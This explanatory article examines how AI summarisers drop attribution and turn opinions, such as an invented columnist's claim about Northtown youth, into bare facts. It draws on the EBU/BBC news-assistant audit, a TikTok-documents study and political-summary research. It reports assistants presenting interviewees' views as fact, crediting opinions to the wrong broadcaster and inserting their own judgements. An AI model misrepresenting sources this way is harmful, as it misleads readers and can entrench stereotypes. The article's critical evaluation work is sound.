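# How AI summaries turn opinion into stated fact, and whether this strengthens stereotypes

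## What a summary loses when it drops the speaker

AI summarisers, programs that shorten texts, now write answers at the top of search results, digests in phone notifications and notes in care records. Much of what they shorten is opinion, such as the views people express in columns, interviews and speeches. *Attribution* is the wording in a text that shows whose claim or opinion it reports. *Attribution loss* occurs when a summary keeps a claim or opinion but no longer shows who holds it.

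The loss matters most when the claim concerns a social group, because readers may then mistake one writer's prejudice for common knowledge. In an invented example, newspaper columnist Anna Reed writes, "In my experience, young people from Northtown don't want to work." Readers of her column know whose judgement this is and roughly what it rests on. The phrase "in my experience" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain or limited. A summary of the column then reads, "Young people from Northtown do not want to work." The summary has dropped both the attribution and the hedge, leaving a *bare fact*, which is a claim stated as fact, whether or not it is true.

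### Facts, opinions and reports of opinions

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a 2018 survey of 5,035 American adults, uses a common distinction between fact and opinion. Evidence can prove or disprove a factual statement, but it cannot settle an opinion, which rests on the values and beliefs of whoever expresses it. A factual statement in this sense can be false, so "Northtown has no railway station" is factual even if the town has one.

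Reed's sentence fits neither class well. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the survey, its director of journalism research, Amy Mitchell, described "borderline" statements, which have some basis in evidence but also express values or are too vague to test. Employment figures and job applications offer some evidence about Reed's claim. But "want" is about motives, "young people" doesn't specify ages, and the sentence gives no number.

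An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy instead defines a fact as a piece of information that nobody seriously disputes, such as that Mars is a planet, and an opinion as one that people do seriously dispute, such as that the Beatles were the greatest rock group. By this definition, Reed's sentence is an opinion as soon as the people of Northtown object to it. The policy accepts the awkward consequence that a "fact" can be false if everybody agrees on it. A belief about an unpopular group could pass for fact in this way if nobody in the writer's own circle questions it.

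Both definitions leave room for a third kind of statement, the factual report that someone holds an opinion. "Reed believes that young people from Northtown don't want to work" is a statement about Reed. It is true if she holds that belief, even if every young person in Northtown is looking for a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses a well-known example from the Superman stories. Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, so "Lois believes that Clark Kent is not strong" is true, while "Clark Kent is not strong" is false. The truth of "Reed believes that *p*" does not establish *p*, whatever claim *p* stands for. Wikipedia's editors use this distinction to write about contested matters. They may write that Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists, but they may not assert it themselves.

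Researchers who train programs to find opinion in the news apply a similar rule. In *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*, Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023) labelled 1,049 sentences from 23 articles. They counted a sentence as subjective if it gave its author's own opinion and as objective if it reported somebody else's, because the writer had not created the quoted content. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition that had earlier adopted these guidelines, still used the rule. A sentence reporting Reed's views would therefore be labelled "objective" whether or not Reed is right.

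Antici and colleagues also ran a pilot in which some annotators saw each sentence inside its article and others saw it alone. Those who saw the article agreed with one another less (0.38 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers suspected that clearly opinionated sentences nearby had led annotators to label ambiguous ones as subjective. The pilot covered only 70 sentences, and this explanation is a guess. If it is right, surrounding sentences help readers recognise opinion even when it isn't attributed to anyone, and a summary removes those sentences along with the speaker's name.

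### Copying and rewording

An *extractive* summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An *abstractive* summary puts the source into new words, and this is what a language model normally writes. The model builds the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the article *x* and the tokens it has already produced, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole summary *y* is the product of these steps:

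P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Training and instructions affect which words a model is likely to generate, but nothing in the process ties a claim to its speaker, so a summary can leave out words like "Reed writes that."

Copying does not fully solve the problem. An extractive summary might contain Reed's sentence word for word and still leave the reader asking whose experience "my experience" was. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had raters judge whole summaries because two passages can each match the source and still mislead together, for instance when a pronoun now refers to the wrong person.

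A summary can also reword a statement and still name the speaker. *SumREN* (2022), a project on summarising what people in the news have said, includes a worked example in which annotators condensed statements by the commentator Charles Hurt. They marked the important phrases and merged them into short sentences. These sentences didn't name a speaker, and one was a flat assertion that Democrats were adding to the division. The annotators added "Charles Hurt suggested that" to the start of the summary only in the last step. Without that step, the summary would have presented a partisan's remarks as fact.

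### Four summaries of one sentence

Reed's sentence could reach a reader in any of these forms.

| Grade | Summary | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Columnist Anna Reed writes that, in her experience, young people from Northtown don't want to work. | Author and hedge |
| B | Columnist Anna Reed writes that young people from Northtown don't want to work. | Author |
| C | Some say that young people from Northtown don't want to work. | A sign that this is opinion |
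| D | Young people from Northtown do not want to work. | The claim alone |

A reader of A can look up the column and confirm that Reed wrote this. Because the claim is presented as her impression, the reader can also ask what experience it is based on, such as whether she has employed people from Northtown, taught there, or only driven through. The answer may be enough for the reader to set the claim aside.

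B still leads back to the column, where careful readers will find the missing hedge. Until they read it, Reed seems to have made a stronger claim than she did, and they may assume she had figures. How serious this is depends on what she meant by "in my experience", which some writers use to limit a claim and others use to assert one politely.

A reader of C knows that the claim is contested but not who made it, and so can't question the source. "Some say" can be true even if only one person holds the view, which makes the report almost impossible to refute. The plural also suggests that others share Reed's view, when they may not. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should make clear who holds a view, preferably by citing a prominent representative.

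A reader of D can test the claim only against outside evidence. A determined reader could look up youth employment in Northtown, but it is unclear from D which figure would refute the claim, and nothing in D prompts the reader to check.

C and D both lose their attribution, but only D is stated as a bare fact. B keeps its attribution but loses a hedge. An audit that counts missing names will flag C but not B, and an audit that counts only bare facts will miss both B and C.

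### Why a link does not replace a name

Many AI products attach a link to each sentence of an answer. Such a link is a *citation*, which identifies the page a claim came from. Wikipedia's guideline on citing sources distinguishes citation from attribution in the text, as in "Rawls argues that X". The guideline requires attribution, in addition to a footnote, for quotations, close paraphrase and statements of opinion or uncertain fact. The University of Minnesota's *Attribution and citation in in-text citations*, a page for student writers, likewise contrasts a name and date in brackets with a phrase built into the sentence.

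A link after grade D would help only readers who opened it. To everyone else, the sentence would look the same as one linked to a census table. The link also identifies a page, which may include remarks from several people. If a shop owner had made the remark in an interview with Reed, a link to Reed's article would not show who said it. Readers might even trust the claim more because they saw a respected newspaper's name beside the link, though the paper never vouched for it.

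Many summarisation researchers use "attribution" to mean something close to citation, which makes the matter harder to follow. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), the attribution of a summary sentence is the source sentence behind it, and raters judge whether the source sentence supports the summary sentence. Rashkin and colleagues use the word to mean that a source document supports a statement. They test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of the statement and asking whether the result is accurate. This measures *faithfulness*, the degree to which a source supports everything in its summary.

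A grade D summary can do well on such a test. "According to the column, young people from Northtown do not want to work" is roughly right, because the test adds the attribution that the summary lacks. Two examples in the raters' instructions suggest that an opinion can pass without attribution if it appears in the source. In the first, a news article about a murderer who carved numbers into his own forehead using a mirror, and got them backwards, called this "a phenomenal case of idiocy". The summary repeated the phrase without attribution and is rated fully attributable. In the second, an answer that called a king "a very good person" is rejected, with the explanation that this was an opinion and that the source did not support it.

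Rashkin and colleagues did tell raters to reject summaries that were misleadingly worded or lacked important context, so a strict rater might still fail D for the missing hedge. But their scores don't measure how often summaries omit the speaker, and many could do so even where the scores are high. Among news summaries that raters could understand on their own, 99.4% of those from an extractive system and 87.2% of those from an abstractive one were fully supported. The gap suggests that copying text from the article helped keep summaries faithful, though both systems are now old.

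### From one opinion to a stereotype

Reed's sentence is a *generic*, a statement about a whole kind or group with no "some", "most" or number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that whether people accept a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the group it is true of. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% are. Generics tolerate exceptions, so a hard-working twenty-year-old from Northtown does not refute grade D. Reed wrote the generic herself, so a summariser that produces D removes the person answerable for the claim without widening it to more people.

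A *stereotype* is a widely shared belief that members of a social group have a certain trait. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) defines the word more broadly, as any belief or claim that a group has a feature, and notes that people express stereotypes as generics, such as "Canadians are nice". *Essentialism* is the stronger belief that a group's members share a deep, fixed nature that explains their traits. According to *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja et al., 2023), "Scots are drunkards" implies that Scots are disposed to drink and are more prone to it than, for instance, the English. The paper also cites psychological evidence that people keep such beliefs when they meet exceptions, by treating each exception as a special case.

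For a summary to strengthen a stereotype in the way that critics fear, four links must hold:

1. The source states an opinion about a group.
2. The summary drops the holder of the opinion.
3. The reader takes the claim as fact.
4. The reader's belief about the group grows stronger.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. A count of summaries that omit the columnist's name is evidence for the second link, but it doesn't show how readers take the claim, since they may recognise an opinion from its tone. A reader who does take D as fact may have believed it already, or may soon forget it. The effect can also shrink quickly from link to link. If one summary in ten left out who held the opinion, and this misled three readers in ten, only three readings in a hundred would reach the third link, and some of those might not change the reader's belief.

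The Pew survey is relevant to the third link. Most respondents correctly classified at least three of five factual statements and three of five opinions, which is only a little better than guessing. When they classed a statement as factual, they overwhelmingly thought it was accurate too. This could be because D leads to belief, or because people more readily class a statement as factual when they already agree with it. The second explanation seems to fit the finding that 37% of Democrats, against 17% of Republicans, classed as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage was essential to the US economy. If it is right, a reader who dislikes Northtown may take even grade A for fact.

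Pew also found that adding a news outlet's name to opinion statements made no difference to how Republicans or Democrats classified them. An outlet's name is a weaker cue than "Reed believes", so this result does not show that attribution is useless, but we can't safely assume that any name will make readers cautious. Attribution might even help a claim spread if readers admire the columnist. To show that the missing speaker makes the difference, a study has to give A and D to comparable readers and compare what they believe about Northtown afterwards.

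### The opposite error

Attributing every claim to a speaker creates a different problem, *false balance*, which is the presentation of a well-established fact as one opinion among several. Suppose reliable records show that nine in ten young people in Northtown work or study. The summary "Some say most young people in Northtown work or study, while Anna Reed disagrees" would give the records and the columnist's impression equal weight, so the needless attribution would protect the stereotype.

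Wikipedia's neutrality policy bars editors from stating opinions as facts and, under its current wording, from stating facts as opinions. They should write that the sky is blue, for example, without naming somebody who believes it. They also have to give competing views space in proportion to their support, which takes knowledge of the wider dispute that a summariser working from a single column may not have. Keeping the attribution already in a source is easier, but columnists rarely write "I think" before every judgement, so a summariser has to tell the judgements from the facts. If Reed's column also mentions that the Northtown shipyard closed in 2019, a summary can state that without her name, but it needs to attribute her sentence about the young people to her.

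## How often journalists found opinion presented as fact

In two evaluations from 2025, people compared AI answers with their sources. The findings are relevant to the second step in the chain, where a summary leaves out who holds an opinion. The sources were mostly news reports, interviews and legal documents, which usually name the speaker, so the findings may not apply to a column like Reed's. Neither study sampled opinion columns or measured stereotypes.

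### The broadcasters' audit

The larger study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four AI assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. These assistants can search the web and write one answer from several pages. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", about Hungary's prime minister at the time. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

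The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 of their journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The EBU's percentages are based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Some broadcasters added local questions, which supplied further examples.

For each criterion, journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected the aspect of the answer under review. On accuracy, for instance, "some issues" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. One criterion was whether the answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact. For this criterion, journalists also considered whether the answer attributed opinions accurately, so a single rating covers both missing and incorrect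 attributions.

| Assistant | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51 (7.5%) | 131 (19.3%) | 467 | 29 | 678 |
| Copilot | 40 (5.9%) | 100 (14.8%) | 509 | 26 | 675 |
| Gemini | 41 (6.1%) | 122 (18.1%) | 468 | 44 | 675 |
| Perplexity | 44 (6.5%) | 121 (17.8%) | 492 | 24 | 681 |
| All | 176 (6.5%) | 474 (17.5%) | 1,936 | 123 | 2,709 |

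The overall rate of significant issues is just under 6.5%, which the EBU rounds to 6%. Including lesser issues, about one answer in four had some fault of this kind. The journalists had to describe only the significant issues in writing, so it is hard to know what the 474 lesser ones were. They could include dropped hedges or a vague "critics say", but that is a guess.

The 6% is a share of all answers, including many to questions that don't call for opinion. For example, the answer to "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" is a number. The EBU didn't count how many answers contained an opinion. If half of them did, the rate among those would be about 13%. Questions that invite judgement had problems more often. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers about whether Orbán was a dictator had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about the World Cup. The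 EBU links the problems in the Orbán answers to the need to separate fact from opinion, but the 40% also includes errors of accuracy and missing context.

Individual broadcasters found significant opinion issues in 1% to 17% of answers. Each rated only about 120 answers, so some spread by chance is inevitable, but a broadcaster with a true rate of 6.5% would rarely find more than about 11%. Either the assistants handle some languages and topics worse than others, or some newsrooms judged more harshly. The EBU gave all the journalists the same definitions and worked examples, but thinks differences in judgement probably still contributed. Project teams later rechecked every significant issue the journalists had reported. This would have removed false alarms, but it was less likely to catch a lost attribution that a journalist had overlooked.

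### Opinions that became facts

The clearest case came from Czech Radio, which asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, and the Czech reviewer complained that the assistant had turned an interviewee's quotes into facts. Without Vondra's name, a reader would probably take the claim for background information and not allow for his politics.

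Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot replied that the United States was matching its trading partners' tariffs and accounting for their subsidies, taxes and regulations. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted. The claim isn't an opinion in Pew's sense, because evidence can settle it. It needed attribution because it came from an interested party and others disputed it, but that makes it an opinion only under Wikipedia's early definition. The journalists' category therefore includes more than opinions, and some of the 176 answers may have involved disputed factual claims like this one.

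A summary can also name its source and still mislead. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", including a lewd joke about his arm. The answer named the segment and the broadcaster but didn't say that the segment was satire. An audit that counted only missing names would not have counted this as an error. Listeners expect a comedian to exaggerate, but a reader who sees only those names may think that Radio France's newsroom reported this.

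The same answer described the gesture as part of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracy theorist communities, and attributed this to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall. Although Gemini gave an attribution, a reader who followed it would still struggle to find out whose interpretation it was.

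Perplexity's answer on why people hate Tesla, also for Radio France, is the published example closest to Reed's column. It used a satirical column to assert that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility and even make the owner ashamed. The answer did not mark this as satire or as one writer's view. The sentence is about how a group of people behave, though "can" makes it weaker than a generic. The EBU presents the case as a poor choice of source and does not list it among its examples of opinion presented as fact, so it may not be one of the 176.

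Another answer came close to generalising about a regional group. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked ChatGPT why East Germany votes for the nationalist party AfD. ChatGPT answered that when the socialist system collapsed, some people were more easily drawn to the party's nationalist and anti-Western rhetoric. The source was a Reddit discussion with a title about why East Germany was "so obsessed" with the AfD. Reddit users are often anonymous. ChatGPT cited the page but stated the claim in its own voice, though it referred to "some people" rather than East Germans in general.

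### Opinions credited to the wrong holder

Some answers attributed an opinion to someone who did not hold it. Sweden's public broadcaster SVT also asked whether Orbán was a dictator, and Gemini replied that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had reported this criticism without joining it, and its reviewer called the answer "deeply troubling". The same answer referred to a Hungarian labour law as a "slave law", in quotation marks but without attribution.

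When a summary credits an opinion to the wrong source, readers can still see that somebody holds it, so they are less likely to take it as fact than if the summary named no source. But the wrong source can give a claim more authority than the real one would. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with financial economist Tom Simonts's view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. That claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

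A vague description of a source can have a similar effect. In an answer about why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, does not wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the man was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. Readers would most want to know about that relationship when weighing the remark, even though the label was not exactly false.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for AI companies and newsrooms, sorts the errors into types. One type is failure to signpost an opinion, and the examples are Vondra's praise of NATO and the White House's account of the tariffs. Another is misleading or incorrect attribution, illustrated by the SVT and ZDF answers. These types roughly match lost and wrong attribution, but the second also includes vague or missing attribution that harms the answer. The audit does not count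 either type separately.

The EBU toolkit also lists some lost attributions under other headings. When SVT asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity mixed claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side made which. The toolkit lists this under missing viewpoints, and an unattributed and misquoted statement by the European Parliament under altered quotes. The 6% is an imperfect measure of attribution loss because it includes wrong attributions and may exclude some lost ones.

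### Opinions that the assistant added

Assistants also added judgements that their sources had not made, which journalists rated separately as "editorialization". The journalists found significant issues of this kind in 141 of the 2,221 answers that referred to their broadcaster's material, again about 6%. ChatGPT, for example, described Trump's ways of setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word and stated no such opinion. A reader would find it hard to tell an added judgement from a real opinion whose holder the assistant had left out, but the two need different remedies. Keeping every name in the source would have preserved Vondra's name, but it would not have stopped ChatGPT from adding "simplistic".

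Public broadcasters have a duty of impartiality, so their journalists may want attribution where other readers would not. A reviewer at the German broadcaster ARD objected to Gemini's statements that it was "crucial" to limit rising temperatures and that slowing climate change required drastic, rapid emissions cuts. The first statement expresses a value, but the second is mostly a claim about cause and effect that climate science strongly supports. The reviewer had reason to object that Gemini credited such statements to ARD without linking to any report. But an assistant that attributed every claim like the second to a named source would risk false balance.

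### Good links, missing names

The audit's most widely quoted findings are that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and that 31% had significant sourcing problems. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, describes the sourcing problems as "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions". The journalists rated whether the sources that an answer provided supported its claims, and they also counted an answer with no direct links as a failure. The 31% figure therefore mostly concerns citation and does not mean that nearly a third of answers left out or misidentified the speaker.

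The results for individual assistants show that an assistant can cite its sources relatively well and still fail to say whose opinions it is reporting. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers and Perplexity in only 15%, yet they had significant problems separating opinion from fact at similar rates (6.1% and 6.5%). In 35 of Perplexity's 44 significant failures on opinion, the problem involved material from the reviewing journalist's own broadcaster, so a public broadcaster's name or link may often have accompanied the misleading sentence. For all four assistants together, the figure was 107 of 176. But the prompts asked for such material, so ordinary questions might produce a lower share.

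### The TikTok documents

In the broadcasters' audit, the assistants found many of their own sources, and a journalist had to trace each claim back to one of them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) avoided this difficulty by supplying 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They tested three tools that a reporter might use to search such a collection: ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents and adds citations.

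The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They put each question to each tool with 10, 100 and 300 documents. Each tool gave 15 answers, except ChatGPT, which gave 10 because it accepted no more than 100 documents. One researcher read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and marked every *hallucination*, meaning content that the documents did not support.

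Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. The researcher classified almost all of them as "miscellaneous" because the classification scheme's specific categories were built around errors such as wrong figures and dates.

Hagar and colleagues found two main patterns among these leftovers. The tools made unsupported remarks about the documents themselves, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also turned attributed opinions into general statements, which the researchers call *attribution drift*. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns that a news article had credited to a source became the tool's own assertions. Some answers kept a phrase such as "is seen as"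 without specifying who saw it that way, as in the grade C summary of Reed's sentence. Attribution drift is a form of attribution loss, which the researchers suggest as a possible new category for evaluations of newsroom tools.

The study is good evidence that the error occurs even when a tool is given the right documents, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. There is no separate count of attribution drift, so the 30% cannot be used as its rate. Even as a rate for all hallucinations, 12 out of 40 is compatible with a true figure from about 18% to 45%. The material covered one topic, and only one person coded it, so there is no way to check whether another reader would have marked the same sentences.

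The paper also contradicts itself about its sample. The methods section gives ChatGPT 10 answers and Gemini 15, while the results section reverses the numbers. The error counts suggest that the methods section is right. The researchers rated 5 hallucinations "alarming" and put these at 14% of the total, which implies about 36 hallucinations. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini had 6 faulty answers, ChatGPT 4 and NotebookLM 2, the total is

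6 × 4 + 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 36.

Swapping Gemini and ChatGPT gives 31, which does not fit. The slip doesn't change the rates, because 6 out of 15 and 4 out of 10 are both 40%.

Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its built-in citations. This is plausible, but the tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents. If all three were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still produce two or fewer of the 12 faulty answers by chance about 7% of the time. Attribution drift appeared both in tools that retrieve passages and in the one that reads all the documents at once. As in the broadcasters' audit, links don't seem to be enough to keep opinions attributed to the people who expressed them.

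The wording of the questions also affects how readers interpret the answers. Two of the five questions asked for the "most dominant arguments" for banning TikTok. A reader who asked for one side's arguments will probably take an unattributed sentence as one of those arguments, even without a senator's name. The same sentence would be more misleading in an answer to "Is TikTok dangerous?" A study of how readers interpret the answers would therefore have to show them the questions too.

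### Readers' trust

In both evaluations, trained reviewers compared answers with sources, which ordinary readers rarely do. Journalists in the broadcasters' audit reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU report's foreword cites a survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Almost half of those under 35 said the same. This makes it more likely that readers would accept a bare fact in a summary, the third link in the chain. But the figures describe what people say about AI summaries in general, and nobody in the audit tested whether readers believed Copilot's sentence about NATO.

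In the same survey, 42% of adults said that they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Respondents held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. SVT therefore has reason to worry about appearing as a critic of Orbán, since it could get some of the blame for Gemini's mistake. But readers would have to notice the error first. A wrong name can look odd to someone who knows the broadcaster, but a missing name is harder to notice, so a summary that leaves out the attribution might mislead readers without reducing their trust.

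### Earlier and later products

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants, using answers from December 2024. It gave the assistants access to its website, asked them about the news and had its journalists review the answers (Owen, 2025, Nieman Lab). According to *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025), by the trade body Digital Content Next, Perplexity called Iran's actions in the Middle East conflict "restrained" and Israel's response "aggressive", though the BBC article used neither description. The trade body gives this as an example of opinion presented as fact, but the assistant added this judgement itself.

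The share of BBC-reviewed answers with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in the first round (about 43 of 362) to 3% in the second (about 7 of 237). The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it happened even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. But the questions also changed. The broadcasters had to agree on the second set further in advance, which probably meant fewer fast-moving stories. The improvement also applies only to the BBC's questions in English, so the 6% for all broadcasters is a better guide to how the assistants performed across languages in mid-2025.

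These products have since changed. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in free ChatGPT by 16 October 2025, days before the EBU published the audit. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat appears to have been published. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026. It also reports that by then 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year before.

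Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a more recent test of a related problem. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI products with false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU had left Google's version of these summaries out of its audit because they often did not appear for news questions. The test results suggest that chatbots now resist known falsehoods fairly well. An opinion like Vondra's is a different problem, because there is no falsehood to debunk and the assistant only needs to attribute the view.

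## What happens when models summarise political opinion articles

Research on political summaries is closer to Reed's case than the 2025 evaluations are, because its source texts include editorials and other partisan articles. Most of it measures *stance*, the side a text takes on an issue, and checks whether a summary leans the same way as its source. A summary can pass that check without showing who holds the opinion. If we set aside Reed's hedge, a summary could present her sentence in four ways.

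| Summary | Stance | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Columnist Anna Reed writes that young people from Northtown don't want to work. | Kept | Kept |
| Young people from Northtown do not want to work. | Kept | Lost |
| Columnist Anna Reed discusses young people and work in Northtown. | Lost | Kept |
| Young people's attitudes to work are under discussion in Northtown. | Lost | Lost |

The bare claim is the worst of the four results, but it would pass a test of stance. The summary in which Reed merely "discusses" the topic would fail the same test, even though it only misrepresents her and does not spread her view of Northtown.

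### How often the stance changes

In *P3SUM*, an early study, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured how often a summary's political leaning differed from its article's. They had six programs summarise 500 random articles from two news collections. Two were OpenAI models from the first ChatGPT period, and four were older summarisers. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, then labelled each article and summary left, centre or right. Depending on the program, only 38% to 45% of summaries kept the article's label. In 22% to 37% of cases, the label switched from left to right or right to left.

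The researchers concluded that summarisers alter authors' political opinions more than half the time. But random labels would match a third of the time, so the classifier's labels show only a weak link between the articles and their summaries. Either the summaries had lost most of the slant, or the classifier could not measure slant reliably in such short texts. Reference summaries, which people had written or selected, differed in label from their articles just as often, 57% of the time in one collection and 61% in another. Liu and colleagues inferred that people distort articles too and that models learn from their example, but a noisy classifier would produce the same figures. Some articles in one collection were not about politics and had no political stance to keep.

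In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They asked for faithful summaries, about 100 tokens long, of 1,000 articles divided evenly between left, centre and right. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, labelled each summary left, centre or right. For the five commercial models, the judge's label matched the article's reference label in 41% to 44% of cases. Most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre.

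The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may account for much of the apparent lack of progress since 2023. When it labelled whole articles from the same corpus, it agreed with the reference labels only about 47% of the time. Even perfect summaries could hardly have scored higher than that, so summarising may have lowered the score by only a few percentage points. The judge did recognise a strong slant. When the researchers told GPT-5 to write from the left, the judge labelled 89% of its summaries left, and when they told it to write from the right, 61% right. For Grok 4 the figures were 95% and 83%. Kennedy and colleagues note that ordinary articles are less pointed than summaries written with a requested slant, which makes the articles' slant harder to detect.

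They suggest that safety training pushes models towards cautious, centrist language. They did not test this explanation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. If they are right, a model might soften Reed's sentence before removing her name.

### Steering a summary back to its author

Liu and colleagues also built a summariser, P3SUM, to keep the author's stance. A classifier that checked an ordinary language model's work in progress would see only the start of the summary. P3SUM uses a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and improves a draft of the whole summary at each step. It works as follows:

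1. The system fills every position in the summary with random scores, one for each word in its vocabulary.
2. The model reads the article and estimates what the finished summary should be.
3. The classifier compares the stance of this estimate with the stance of the article.
4. The system changes the scores in whatever direction makes the article's stance more likely.
5. It converts the scores into a provisional choice of words, adds back some noise, less each time, and returns to step 2. It does this 1,000 times.

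The fourth step follows the rule

*S*′ = *S* + λ∇*f*(*y* | *S*),

where *S* is the set of scores, *y* is the article's stance and *f* is the classifier's score for that stance. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a change in *S* raises this score fastest, and λ sets the size of the change.

On a collection of political articles, P3SUM's summaries kept the article's political label 54% of the time. Without the steering step, they kept it 34% of the time, no better than chance. The gain over other systems was smaller than the paper's headline figure of "up to 13.7%" suggests, because that figure is a relative improvement, from 48.7% to 55.3%, on general news. On the political articles, Vicuna, an ordinary language model, reached 53.5% when the researchers told it to respect the article's political bias. The same instruction made Falcon, another model, slightly worse.

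P3SUM also had an advantage in these tests, because the same classifier steered its summaries and scored them. Liu and colleagues therefore had people check its summaries of 150 political articles. The checkers found that 59% kept the article's stance, which supports the automatic result, but only 49% were faithful to the article's facts.

The method has a more basic limit in a case like Reed's, because the classifier responds to political slant and the rule doesn't reward the system for naming the writer. If "Reed writes that" made a sentence look more neutral, steering could even favour omitting those words.

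One of the paper's examples shows that a summary can preserve an article's political stance while presenting its opinion as fact. The older summariser T5 was given an opinionated article against extending tax cuts for the highest earners. It copied the article's verdict that "the case for the top-level tax cuts is increasingly shaky" without marking it as anyone's opinion. The classifier labelled both the article and the summary left, so T5 succeeded on stance. The classifier labelled P3SUM's summary of the same article right-leaning, and that summary also garbled the facts.

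### Keeping the strong words

Another approach is to keep the words that express the judgement. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) studied moral framing, which is language that presents an action as right or wrong. In their opening example, a journalist quotes environmental groups' harsh criticism of a US climate plan. A summary that said only that the groups "criticized the US plan" would tell readers whose opinion it was, but not how harsh it was.

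The researchers compared five prompts on 60 news articles. In the plainest, they only asked the model for a summary. In another, they gave it a list of morally charged words that a trained classifier had found in the article and asked it to keep as many as possible. Eight media and communication experts rated, from 1 to 5, how well the summaries of 24 articles kept the moral framing. Their average rating rose from 2.83 with the plain prompt to 3.96 with the word list. Crowd workers rated summaries of all 60 articles, and their average rose much less, from 3.15 to 3.40.

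The word-list summaries also contained more quotations, with an average of 3.4, compared with 1.2 in the plain summaries and 4.3 in the articles. This could help with attribution, since quotation marks show readers that the words belong to somebody else. However, Liscio and colleagues counted quotations, not named speakers. A summary could quote the claim that young people from Northtown "don't want to work" without naming Reed. It could also drop a quotation but still attribute the view to the speaker by name.

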